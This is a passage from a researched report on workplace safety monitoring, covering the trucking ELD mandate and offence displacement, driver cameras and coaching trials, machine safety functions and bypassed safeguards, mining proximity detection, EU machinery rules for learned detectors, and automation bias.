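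By contrast, unsafe-driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes, increased. Owner-operators averaged 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, while violations by large carriers rose 6.5%. At that rate, owner-operators would have averaged about 264 a week, so the actual figure was about 35% higher than expected. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated a 26% increase for single-truck carriers.

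The raw crash count rose 11.6% for owner-operators and, according to Lockridge's *ELD Mandate* (2022), 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. It fell slightly for large carriers. Scott and colleagues concluded only that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers and may have risen.

That caution seems right. A one-truck business and a giant fleet may respond very differently to a busy freight year, and more miles mean more violations and crashes. The researchers adjusted for national freight volume and the number of registered carriers, but neither measures how far each truck drove. The data also stop five months after strict enforcement began, when drivers may still have been adjusting. The finding on hours violations is solid, and the finding on unsafe driving is fairly strong. The crash finding is the weakest, and it can't rule out a benefit as small as the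 one the government forecast.

### Why drivers sped up

Scott and colleagues explain the pattern as offence displacement, a concept from criminology in which monitored violations fall while unmonitored ones rise. The device did not remove truck drivers' reasons for breaking the rules, so they broke them in other ways.

Most long-distance drivers earn by the mile, and they don't get overtime pay. A day's earnings are therefore:

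earnings = pay per mile × average speed × hours driven

A driver who averages 60 miles an hour for the full 11 hours covers 660 miles. That leaves three of the 14 hours for loading, fuel, meals and parking, and any further delay cuts into driving time. After a five-hour wait like the Schmitts', with no other breaks, nine hours remain, enough for 540 miles. The driver loses 18% of the day's pay through no fault of their own. Drivers could hide the wait in a paper log, but with an ELD, speed is the only part of the formula they still control. Covering 660 miles in nine hours takes an average of 73 miles an hour.

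Deadlines have a similar effect. Scott told FreightWaves that some drivers had said they would be "racing against the clock". The pressure comes largely from customers, who have no reason to load or unload trucks quickly because the driver's waiting time costs them little or nothing. A 2018 federal study found that 15 more minutes of waiting raised the expected crash rate by 6.2%.

Whether displacement cancels the benefit depends on how dangerous each kind of violation is. Suppose, as a simplification, that crashes rise and fall in proportion to violations. If excessive hours cause a share a of single-truck carriers' crashes and unsafe driving causes a share b, the change in crashes is:

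change in crashes = 0.26b − 0.43a

The mandate reduces crashes only if excessive hours cause more than about 0.6 times as many crashes as unsafe driving does. If unsafe driving caused 30% of crashes, for example, excessive hours would have to cause more than 18%. The University of Arkansas summary describes the known link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited and the link with unsafe driving as much stronger, so a net benefit is doubtful.

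A later study also suggests that hours violations are a poor guide to danger. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) analysed records from 2009 to 2022 for 1,365 carriers with at least 100 trucks each. Hours violations fell substantially, partly because of the mandate. Carriers that used only contracted owner-operators had 32% more hours violations than carriers with only employee drivers, but about 5% fewer injury crashes. The contractors may have been more experienced, but the researchers could not check this.

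### The analysis that found less speeding

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, told the trucking magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry were dramatically lower in the eight months after 1 April 2018 than in the eight months before. Carriers often buy tracking systems along with their ELDs, and he credited these systems, which let the office see how fast each truck is going. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

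Bryan gave no figures, and his "before" period included more than three months of the mandate. It also ran mostly through autumn and winter, while his "after" period covered spring and summer. Both results could still be true, because an industry-wide total includes big fleets, whose managers look at speed data, while owner-operators have no manager to do so. Scott and colleagues also counted violations other than speeding. FMCSA's figures, as reported by FreightWaves, show the share of drivers with speeding violations rising from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, but they don't show what happened when the mandate began.

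If Bryan is right, displacement depends on what else the employer can see and on whether anyone acts on it.

### Flexibility and fraud

FMCSA announced two pilot programs in September 2025 to test looser rules and plans to launch them fully in 2027, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026). In one, drivers can split their 10 hours off into two periods if they spend at least five consecutive hours of one period in the truck's sleeping berth. In the other, they can pause the 14-hour clock for between 30 minutes and three hours (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). A three-hour pause during loading would have moved the Schmitts' limit from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m., but might not have saved a morning appointment, because driving later also delays the end of the 10 hours off.

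These programs give some judgement back to drivers, who can rest when they are tired or when a warehouse keeps them waiting. They leave per-mile pay unchanged, so a driver could also use a pause to fit in more miles. An early test of the sleeping-berth program involved nine drivers, enough to try out the procedures but far too few to measure safety.

Some drivers and carriers have gone back to falsifying their hours. One method is to log part of the driving under a co-driver who doesn't exist. Lockridge reports that some ELD providers have cooperated with carriers in manipulating records. Manufacturers certify their own devices. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, now wants independent certification, as in Canada.

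*Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that FMCSA removed 133 electronic logging devices from its approved list in November 2026. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) explains that removal may not end the problem, because dozens of registered devices may run on the same software under different names.

Since April 2026, inspectors have taken drivers off the road for false records that result from tampering. They did so 146 times in 53,271 driver inspections during an annual inspection drive that focused on tampering in 2026, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations*. That is one in 365 inspections, excluding any tampering they missed. Lockridge cites an analysis from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors, which found that fleets caught tampering had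 a 56% higher crash rate. Part of the gap is probably because carriers willing to fake their logs may also skimp on brakes and training.

### From logging hours to filming drivers

An employer who worries about displacement can monitor more of what drivers do. The mandate made this easier. LPE Project's *labor under many eyes* calls the mandate the backbone of corporate surveillance in trucking, because carriers that had to buy a connected device could then add other functions. The law requires only a record of working time, but add-on software can track a truck minute by minute and reprimand the driver for braking too hard.

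Cameras add a view of the driver. Such systems detect an event, classify it, turn it into a score and attach a consequence. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of one such system in American trucks, from before AI took over much of this process.

When a sensor in the cab detected hard braking, swerving or a sudden jolt, the unit saved video of the 15 seconds before the event and the 15 seconds after. Trained observers at the system's vendor checked the clip for about 60 behaviours, from texting to driving without a seat belt. They added up points for each behaviour to give a severity score from 0 to 4. Supervisors could then open the clips with a score of 3 or 4 and talk to the driver.

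In newer systems, software does the observers' work. It analyzes the video continuously, so a jolt is no longer needed to start recording. It can look for a phone in the driver's hand or estimate drowsiness from the share of time the eyes are closed, but it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the cameras on building sites.

The older system shows why classification matters. Bell and colleagues had observers review a random sample of clips, 59,718 of which gave a clear view. The observers saw no risky driving in 55% of these. The researchers had made the trigger more sensitive than usual, so the usual commercial setting would produce fewer harmless clips. Even so, a hard stop often means that the driver reacted well to someone else's mistake, and a score based on raw events would count that against the driver.

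The trigger level also affects what a score means. In its ordinary service, the vendor changed the level when necessary to keep clips coming in, because drivers had learned to "drive softer". A driver might brake more gently but keep using a phone, and the camera would never save a clip of it, which is another case of offence displacement, this time within a single system. Adjusting the trigger helps the vendor catch such drivers, but if pay depended on the number of clips, a driver who really had improved might go unrewarded.

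Drivers can also satisfy a sensor without becoming safer. Bell and colleagues cite a study of ambulance crews in which some drivers may have buckled their seat belts behind their backs.

### Amazon's delivery vans

Many of Amazon's parcels reach customers in vans driven by employees of small contractors, which Amazon calls Delivery Service Partners. In 2021 Amazon began installing Netradyne cameras in these vans. Each unit has four lenses, one facing the driver. The software checks for events such as following too closely, running a stop sign or looking away from the road. It gives a spoken warning for some of them and uploads a clip.

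The events feed into a weekly score. Drivers told the news site Vice in 2021 that the score affected their bonuses, and that the cameras had marked them down when another car cut in front of them or when they looked at a side mirror. Contractors' bonuses from Amazon also depended on the scores, so a contractor had a financial reason to press drivers about events it might consider mistaken.

Contractors can dispute an event, but one driver told Vice that Amazon did not answer when his employer asked for the images behind his score. Amazon says the cameras make drivers and the public safer. It said that in a 2020 trial over two million miles of delivery routes, accidents fell by 48% and distracted driving by 45%. Amazon reported these figures without a comparison group, and the drivers' accounts show that errors happen but not how often.

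Even a small error rate can distort drivers' scores. Suppose a driver glances at the mirrors 1,000 times a day and the software mistakes one glance in 2,000 for distraction, a specificity of 99.95%. A careful driver would average two or three false events in a five-day week, while a colleague on a country route who needs a third as many glances would average fewer than one. If a bonus requires no more than one event, the score partly measures who got the busy route. Giving the best routes to the best scorers would then widen the gap.

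Reviewing events only when someone complains misses errors that drivers don't have time to dispute. The government's safety scores for carriers have a similar problem. FMCSA leaves a crash out of a carrier's score if the carrier shows that it could not have prevented it. Lockridge reports that carriers with one truck disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, about 0.1%, while carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291, or 9.2%. An owner-operator who drives full time has no staff to do the paperwork. Scott and Balthrop found that these differences made large firms look 25% safer than independent drivers, without making the scores any better at predicting crashes. A van driver who must contest a clip after a ten-hour shift is in much the same position as the owner-operator. Reviewing a random sample of each driver's events would also catch errors that nobody reports.

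Some unions have bargained for limits on cameras in vehicles, and some drivers have gone to court over them.

### Warning lights and coaching

Cameras can improve driving when people use them to teach drivers. Bell and colleagues ran the most careful test of this from April 2012 to July 2014, with 315 vehicles at 20 sites of two American companies. One company delivered goods to convenience stores and the other serviced oil and gas sites.

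The researchers split the sites into three groups and the study into four periods. In the first period, nobody received individual feedback. In the second, one group got only a light in the cab, which stayed green during safe driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. Another group got the light plus coaching, and the third served as the control. In the third period, the two feedback groups swapped. In the last, all feedback stopped. Cameras ran in every vehicle throughout, and all sites, including the controls, saw a weekly graph of how safely their drivers were driving overall.

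In coaching sessions, the supervisor and driver privately watched and discussed the driver's own clips. Supervisors were supposed to hold a session every week with each driver who had a serious clip, and to praise good driving as well. They coached 88% of those drivers at least once, though only 52% at one site.

To measure the result fairly, the researchers kept the trigger level fixed and picked one clip at random per vehicle per day. They then compared how much the odds of a serious clip fell at each group of sites:

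| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Light plus coaching, against control | 0.52 | 0.33–0.82 |
| Light only, against control | 0.86 | 0.51–1.43 |
| Light plus coaching, against light only | 0.61 | 0.43–0.86 |
| After feedback ended, against control | 0.27 | 0.12–0.60 |

An odds ratio of 0.52 means that the odds of a clip being serious fell to about half what the control group's trend would predict. If 10% of clips would otherwise have been serious, about 5.5% were.

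The light alone had no clear effect, but the confidence interval runs from a halving of the odds to a sizeable increase, so the trial does not rule out a benefit. It did show that adding coaching helps. The improvement outlasted the feedback, and the gap between the coached drivers and the control group was even larger in the last period. Coached drivers may have kept their new habits, but the gap could also have grown because the control group slipped back.

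The trial's main weakness is that it measured risky driving and not crashes, since the vendor did not score collisions because of concerns about liability. The researchers also assigned the oil and gas sites at random but not the delivery sites, and the vendor, which had an interest in the outcome, used its own observers to score the clips.

Other field studies had similar results. Bell and colleagues describe earlier research in which risky events fell by 37% at one long-haul carrier and 52% at another when drivers were coached with video, but that study lasted only four months and had no control group. Researchers at Virginia Tech followed 354 drivers in seven fleets over 3.8 million miles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. During nine months of monitoring or coaching, serious safety events fell by 64% in one fleet and 37% in another. The magazine says drivers improved in most cases but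 gives no figures for the other five fleets.

Estimates of crashes prevented are much less certain. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) describes a cost calculator that assumes video monitoring prevents between 20% and 52.2% of large-truck crashes involving driver error, at a price of $525 per vehicle plus $40 a month. The article notes that most earlier studies relied on simulations or probability models. NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, where Bell works, still lists as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often also crash more often.

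None of these studies tested a system that docks a driver's bonus automatically. In Bell's trial, drivers talked with a supervisor who could see the clip, hear their explanation, and drop the matter if another car had cut in. These conversations took up supervisors' time every week, and an automatic score would save that time.

The Virginia Tech researchers also ended the monitoring after nine months and tracked the drivers for another two months, and serious events stayed lower. If that holds over longer periods, an employer could film drivers for a few months, coach them and then turn the inward-facing camera off.

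## Machines with the power to stop work

Machines in factories, mines and chemical plants have long carried devices that can stop them, whereas electronic logging devices can't apply a vehicle's brakes. A safety function is an automatic action, such as stopping a machine, that brings equipment to a safe state. Safety functions delegate the decision most fully because the device acts alone.

An interlock is a switch on a guard door that cuts the power when the door opens. A light curtain is a row of infrared beams in front of a press, and the press stops when a hand breaks one of them. An emergency shutdown system closes a fuel or chemical line when the pressure passes a limit. A proximity detection system halts a mining machine when someone comes too close.

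### Sensor, logic and actuator

A safety function consists of a sensor that measures something, a logic unit that compares the measurement with a limit, and an actuator that does the physical work. On a press, the light curtain detects the hand, the logic unit (sometimes just a pair of relays) switches off its output, and the brake stops the tool. If this takes 0.15 seconds and a hand moves at 2 metres per second, the hand covers 30 cm before the press stops, so the curtain has to be more than 30 cm from the tool. The calculation is the same as for the forklift, without the driver's reaction time.

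The safe state is usually a stop because most machines injure people with moving parts. A machine also stops when it loses power. Engineers therefore let the machine run only while it receives a steady "all clear" signal. A cut cable or a dead sensor interrupts the signal and stops the machine, just as an open door would. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a machine to stop or be unable to start if a component of an interlocked guard fails or is missing.

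Some equipment is more dangerous when it stops. An overheating chemical reactor needs its cooling pump to keep running, and a lifting magnet that loses power drops its load. The regulation therefore requires that emergency stops work "without creating additional risks" and that machines not drop what they are holding.

As a rule, a device is allowed to stop work, but a person has to decide to resume it. A stop command takes priority over a start command, and releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine.

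### Safety integrity levels

A safety function may go unused for years, and a fault can stay hidden all that time. If the contacts of a relay weld together, the press runs normally until someone reaches into it and it doesn't stop. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, based partly on the average probability that the function fails when needed:

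| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Fails at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 time in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 time in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 time in 10,000 |

For a single device, the usual estimate is:

average probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The division by two gives the average probability of failure between tests. The chance that the device has failed is zero just after a successful test and grows roughly in proportion to time until the next one, so the average is half the final value. A device with a dangerous undetected failure rate of 0.000001 per hour, tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), has an average probability of 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044. It fails about once in 230 demands, which puts it in level 2.

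Testing the same device every month brings the figure down to 0.00037, in the range of level 3, while testing it every five years raises it to 0.022, or level 1. An employer who postpones tests therefore weakens the protection without touching the machine. (The probability alone doesn't earn a level, since the standard also covers design, redundancy and software.)

The function's probability of failure is roughly the sum of the probabilities for its three parts. If the device above is a sensor and the valve it controls fails three times as often, the valve contributes 0.013 and the total is at least 0.0175. The function then reaches only level 1, however good the sensor is.

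These figures suit functions that are rarely needed. If the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, a shutdown system with a 0.0044 probability of failing when needed fails to act about once in 2,300 years. A light curtain may have to act several times a day. For functions needed more than once a year, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures to under 0.00001 per hour for level 1 and under 0.000001 per hour for level 2.

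### A detector that misses one person in a hundred

Suppose a forklift brakes when a neural network recognises a person in front of it. If the network misses one person in 100, its probability of failure on demand is 0.01, the boundary between safety integrity levels 1 and 2. Any additional chance of hardware failure puts the system in level 1.

The forklift's sensor is also needed far more often than a tank's. The warehouse in the earlier example had 100 dangerous encounters a month, so this detector would miss about one person a month. Even if the warehouse runs round the clock, that is 0.0014 failures per hour, about 140 times the limit for level 1. Most misses wouldn't end in an injury, because the driver or the pedestrian would react, but the safety function would still have failed.

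The 1 in 100 is also less dependable than the 0.0044. Relays fail at a fairly steady rate, and a test reveals a failed relay so that someone can replace it. A network that misses a man kneeling behind a pallet has no broken part to replace, and it will probably miss him again after every test. Testing more often therefore doesn't lower the figure, and the formula doesn't apply.

An average miss rate can hide such cases. Suppose 99% of the people in the truck's path are upright, and the network misses 0.5% of them. The other 1% are kneeling or lying down, and it misses half of them. Overall it misses about 1 in 100 people, but a mechanic kneeling beside a conveyor has a 50% chance of being missed.

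Showing that a detector has a low miss rate takes many tests. If it finds 300 people out of 300, one can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, it must find 3,000 out of 3,000. The tests have to be independent, so 30 video frames of the same person count as little more than one. The result also holds only for people and conditions like those in the tests, and a warehouse may change its lighting, uniforms or stack heights soon afterward.

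### Missed stops and needless stops

Moving a detector's threshold only trades missed stops for needless ones, but adding sensors gives engineers more choices. Suppose each sensor misses 1 dangerous event in 100 and causes two needless stops a year, and that the sensors' errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Missed events | Needless stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Two sensors, either can stop the machine | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
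| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 50 | almost none |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 3 in 10,000 | almost none |

With three sensors, a plant can have few missed stops and few needless ones, but it needs extra equipment. The sensors also have to fail for different reasons. Three cameras running the same neural network would probably all miss the kneeling mechanic. A camera, a laser scanner and a pressure mat would be a better combination because they detect people in different ways.

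Needless stops reduce output and may jam or spoil material, and someone has to go to the machine to find out what happened. A press that stops needlessly four times an hour for three minutes each time loses a fifth of its output, which gives its operators a strong reason to get rid of the device.

### Why people disable protective devices

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examined how often and why people in Germany disable safeguards. According to its publisher, the accident insurers' federation HVBG, about 1,000 experts estimated that people had tampered with protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from HVBG's successor DGUV, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people had defeated safeguards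 on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently.

Most respondents (57.3%) thought the practice had become less common over ten years. The two totals also suggest a decline, but this may be because the newer study included other industries. DGUV describes the earlier study as covering metalworking machines, and the newer estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6%.

Both figures are estimates by people who work in safety, and nobody checked them by inspecting the machines. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, trade journals and social media, which probably attracted people interested in the subject.

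Respondents said that people disable safeguards most often to clear faults (63.3%), to set up or adjust the machine (52.1%) and to repair it (51.1%). These jobs often require someone to watch the machine moving, which is impossible if opening the guard stops it. DGUV's German guidance lists the lack of a suitable operating mode as a frequent cause. It also lists devices that hinder work unnecessarily and machines that often break down because firms use them for jobs they weren't designed for. A safeguard disabled for a rare task may stay disabled because nobody has a reason to restore it.

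About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently disable movable guards, such as interlocked doors, compared with 32% for fixed guards and 15% for light barriers and similar devices. DGUV attributes the lower figure for light barriers to people finding them less of a hindrance.

Managers often know. Half of respondents (50.7%) reported a case in which a superior was aware of a disabled safeguard, and only 16.9% could rule it out. DGUV compared the firms where managers tolerated the practice with those where they didn't:

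| | Managers tolerated it | Managers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with disabled safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently disabled safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting a resulting accident | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as evidence of managers' influence, which is plausible. But a manager can also learn from an accident that a guard isn't working, so some of the causation may be reversed.

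Permanently disabling a safeguard overrides all its future decisions and endangers people who don't know it has been disabled. In *GERMANY* (2022), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to the practice. Otto (2019), in *Checklist*, cites experts' estimate that disabling safeguards causes a quarter of accidents on stationary machines.

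Stricter discipline would not remove most of these reasons. The Machinery Regulation requires protective devices that are hard to bypass, but it allows a special mode for work with a guard open. In that mode, the machine makes dangerous movements only while the operator holds down a control, and only under reduced risk, for example at low speed. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* recommends such modes, and suggests that firms identify the incentives to bypass each machine's safeguards and deal with the strongest first. The best time to do this is before buying the machine. In the DGUV survey, about 65% of large firms considered bypassing when buying machines, compared with 34% of firms with under 50 employees. Disabled safeguards were also more common in these smaller firms.

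### Mining machines that stop near people

A continuous mining machine cuts coal and loads it in one operation. Its operator usually works on foot in the same narrow tunnel, using a remote control. The US mine safety regulator, MSHA (2015), reviewed accidents in underground coal mines from 1984 to 2013 and found 75 deaths from pinning, crushing or striking that a proximity detection system could have prevented. Continuous mining machines were involved in 34 of them.

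In a common design, the machine generates a magnetic field, and a unit worn by each miner uses the field's strength to estimate the distance to the machine. The system warns miners who come near and stops the machine if they come closer. American rules have required such systems on continuous mining machines since 16 March 2018, according to MSHA. Full-face machines, which cut the whole width of a tunnel at once, are exempt. The rule also follows the principle of the safe state, because a machine with a faulty detection system may move only to reach a safe place for repair.

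MSHA's *Final Rule on Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines* (2015) forecast that the rule would prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries over ten years. About 11 people would have died at the earlier rate, so MSHA was assuming that the systems would prevent about four in five of those deaths.

The forecast is based on old accident reports. These can show that a working system would have stopped the machine in time, but not how often the systems will be faulty, how often miners will leave their units behind, or whether crews will stand closer to a machine they expect to stop.

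Deaths since the March 2018 deadline could test MSHA's forecast. At the old rate, about ten people would have died by late 2026, compared with about two if MSHA was right. But American coal mining has shrunk, so a lower count alone wouldn't show that the systems prevented deaths.

A fairer test would compare continuous mining machines with the vehicles that carry coal away from the cutting area. These vehicles work in the same mines, and the 2015 rule didn't cover them. The US Department of Labor reported that accidents with them killed 42 miners and injured 179 between 1984 and 2014, and that only 155 of about 2,116 vehicles had proximity detection in June 2015. If deaths at continuous mining machines have since fallen much faster than deaths at vehicles without proximity detection, the systems probably caused most of the decline.

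In September 2015, MSHA proposed extending the requirement to these vehicles. NIOSH agreed in its *Comments on Proposed Rule* that the systems could prevent deaths and injuries. An extension would protect more miners but gradually remove the comparison group, which is a reason to collect the data before each deadline.

### Learned detectors in law and standards

Learned detectors appeal partly because they might give people less reason to disable them. A light curtain stops a machine for a pallet as readily as for a person, while a camera system can be trained to tell them apart. In the DGUV survey, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", which include such cameras, as a way to keep people from disabling safety devices, more than chose any other measure.

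Reliability figures apply only while the device is in use. Suppose a guard has a probability of failure on demand of 0.0044, but people have permanently disabled it on 10% of machines, the average in the survey. The chance that it won't act, across all the machines, is 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1, or about 0.104. A detector that misses 1 person in 100 would fail less often than this guard if people disabled the detector on fewer than about 9.5% of machines. This comparison is too favorable to the learned detector, though, because it would often replace a light curtain, which people disable less often than a guard. Better operating modes might also keep the guard in use without adding the detector's misses.

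The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The EU's stated reasons are that such systems depend on data, are hard to understand, act autonomously and connect to other devices. The requirement doesn't cover software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

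A neural network that its maker trains in a laboratory and then freezes is hard to classify, because machine learning produced it but it doesn't change once installed. Exempting such networks would leave much of the problem unaddressed, since a frozen network can fail to detect a kneeling mechanic just as easily as a network that keeps learning.

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), manufacturers' associations worried that firms and authorities would interpret the new provisions differently, so they asked to delay independent assessment until at least 24 months after the official guide to the regulation clarifies them. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the delay, and the starting date has not changed.

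The regulation also requires a learning machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Its software-based safety systems must be able to record their safety decisions, and the records must be kept for a year.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver and the safety representative have no record showing why. The required records would help only partly, because they are only for authorities that request them to check whether the machine complies with the regulation, so the driver would still depend on an inspector taking up the case.

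Ståhl and Romani also object to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which in July 2026 removed machinery from most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and required the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in the meantime, but the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

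Technical standards are also unfinished. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes risks and methods for using AI in safety functions but sets no binding requirements. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, will follow. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Manufacturers will therefore have to apply the new law before there are agreed European standards for AI under it.

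### A simple layer around a learned one

TR 5469 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. BSI, the British standards body, lists the second approach in the scope of the TS 22440 series. That approach is the usual design because it doesn't require anyone to prove that the learned part is reliable.

In a driverless warehouse truck, a neural network may recognise people, plan the route and choose the speed. A separate laser scanner with simple logic measures the distance to whatever is ahead and cuts power to the motor when anything enters the stopping zone. The network can slow or stop the truck at any time, but it can't cancel the scanner's stop. The scanner doesn't need to distinguish people from pallets, so engineers can certify it by ordinary methods.

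The network can still reduce needless stops by slowing the truck early. With the braking assumed earlier, the truck needs 2.25 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, but only 0.25 metres from 1 metre per second. If the scanner's zone shrinks as the measured speed falls, a slower truck can pass through a crowded aisle without tripping the scanner. The speed measurement then has to be part of the certified layer too, because a reading that is too low would make the zone too short.

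If the network misses 1 person in 100, the scanner fails to act in 0.44% of cases, and their failures are independent, both fail about once in 23,000 encounters. In the warehouse with 100 dangerous encounters a month, that is once in 19 years, compared with once a month for the network alone. Joint failures will be more frequent in practice, because some conditions make both fail. Dust can blind a camera and a scanner together, and neither can stop the truck in time for someone who steps out half a metre in front of it. A scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor may also miss a person leaning into the truck's path from a shelf.

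This protection works only if the network can't overrule the certified scanner. A warehouse manager who is tired of trucks stopping for stray boxes may want the scanner to ignore anything the network identifies as a box. That would prevent many needless stops, but if the network mistook a person for a box, neither the network nor the scanner would protect them.

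## When people follow, ignore or overrule the system

A safety function stops a press without waiting for anyone, but most of the software described so far needs a person to act on its output. A supervisor opens the camera alert, an inspector drives to the workplace at the top of the list, and a forklift driver brakes when the buzzer sounds. That person can go wrong in four ways:

| System's output | Person's mistake | Usual name |
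|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice or a false alarm | Acts on it without checking | Automation bias (error of commission) |
| No alarm, although there is a hazard | Doesn't look for it | Automation bias (error of omission), or complacency |
| A correct alarm after many false ones | Ignores it | Alarm fatigue |
| Correct advice | Replaces it with a worse judgement | Algorithm aversion |

Telling supervisors that the software makes errors may lead them to check it more carefully, but it may also lead them to ignore it when it is right.

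### Following wrong advice

Human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation, but some of the most striking results come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

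No hospital would buy a product that was wrong 12 times in 40, so the experiment measures how people treat advice they trust and can't be used to estimate how often radiologists make mistakes at work. The result is still worrying for workplace safety, because a site supervisor looking at a camera alert usually has less time than a radiologist and less training in judging images.

Telling people that the software can be wrong seems to help only a little while they are using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images of dark and light cells with a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of image. They misjudged those images 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone. Participants who read a warning about AI errors misjudged them 32% of the time. The warning made more difference in a second phase, where the error rates were 15% with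 it and 24% without.

Language models can help people find hazards. *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design* (Uddin, Albert and Tamanna, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which 162 engineering students looked for construction hazards at the design stage. Those with ChatGPT found about 40% more. But the total can't show whether students also accepted wrong suggestions or overlooked hazards that ChatGPT left out.

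In slides from August 2026, Michigan Technological University's safety office warns that understaffed teams reviewing AI-written procedures "edit for style" instead of checking the physical steps. This is a practitioner's opinion, but experiments on other tasks point the same way. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but did not clearly improve where it was wrong. When the model's answer was wrong, people who saw it adopted it more often than not.

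### Missing what the system did not flag

When software misses a hazard, nothing on the screen gives the supervisor reason to doubt it. The closest figures come from *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026), which compared ways of listing risks in software projects. The AI's list alone captured 4 risks (36.4%), a team without AI captured 11 (78.6%), and a team that started from the AI's list but had to search for risks the AI had missed captured 13 (86.7%).

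The AI's list made the team go through the categories of risk systematically, whereas the team without it concentrated on problems it remembered from recent projects. The study seems to have had only one team per condition, so the teams may have differed in skill. Still, the instruction to look for what is missing is easy to copy. A planner using a system like HARNESS, which missed hazards particular to a facility, could be required to list at least one hazard missing from its report or explain why there is none.

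Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

Complacency can cancel the benefit of a detector, depending on how many hazards the detector finds. Suppose a supervisor walking the site finds 60% of hazards. If a camera finds 90% and the supervisor keeps looking as before, together they find 96%, assuming their misses are unrelated. If the supervisor stops looking, the camera alone still finds 90%. But if the camera finds only 50% and the supervisor stops looking, fewer hazards are found than before the camera was installed.

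### When an alarm is worth a stop

False alarms can cancel the benefit of correct warnings. In the first of two laboratory experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound helped people spot road hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner, even when it was only 80% reliable. A car at 50 km/h covers 5.6 metres in that time. In the second experiment, the errors included false alarms, and the benefit disappeared however reliable the warnings were. The experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared, so the false alarms may not be the whole explanation.

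Warning people earlier doesn't solve the problem, because the threat may never reach them. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* describes how these false alerts damage a system's credibility and make people less likely to respond next time.

On a safe site, nearly every alarm is false. *A GRU-Based Model for Detecting Common Accidents of Construction Workers* describes a trial of an accident-detecting phone app with 35 workers on four construction projects. The app raised many alarms but no accidents happened, so its precision was zero and a worker could have ignored every alarm without harm.

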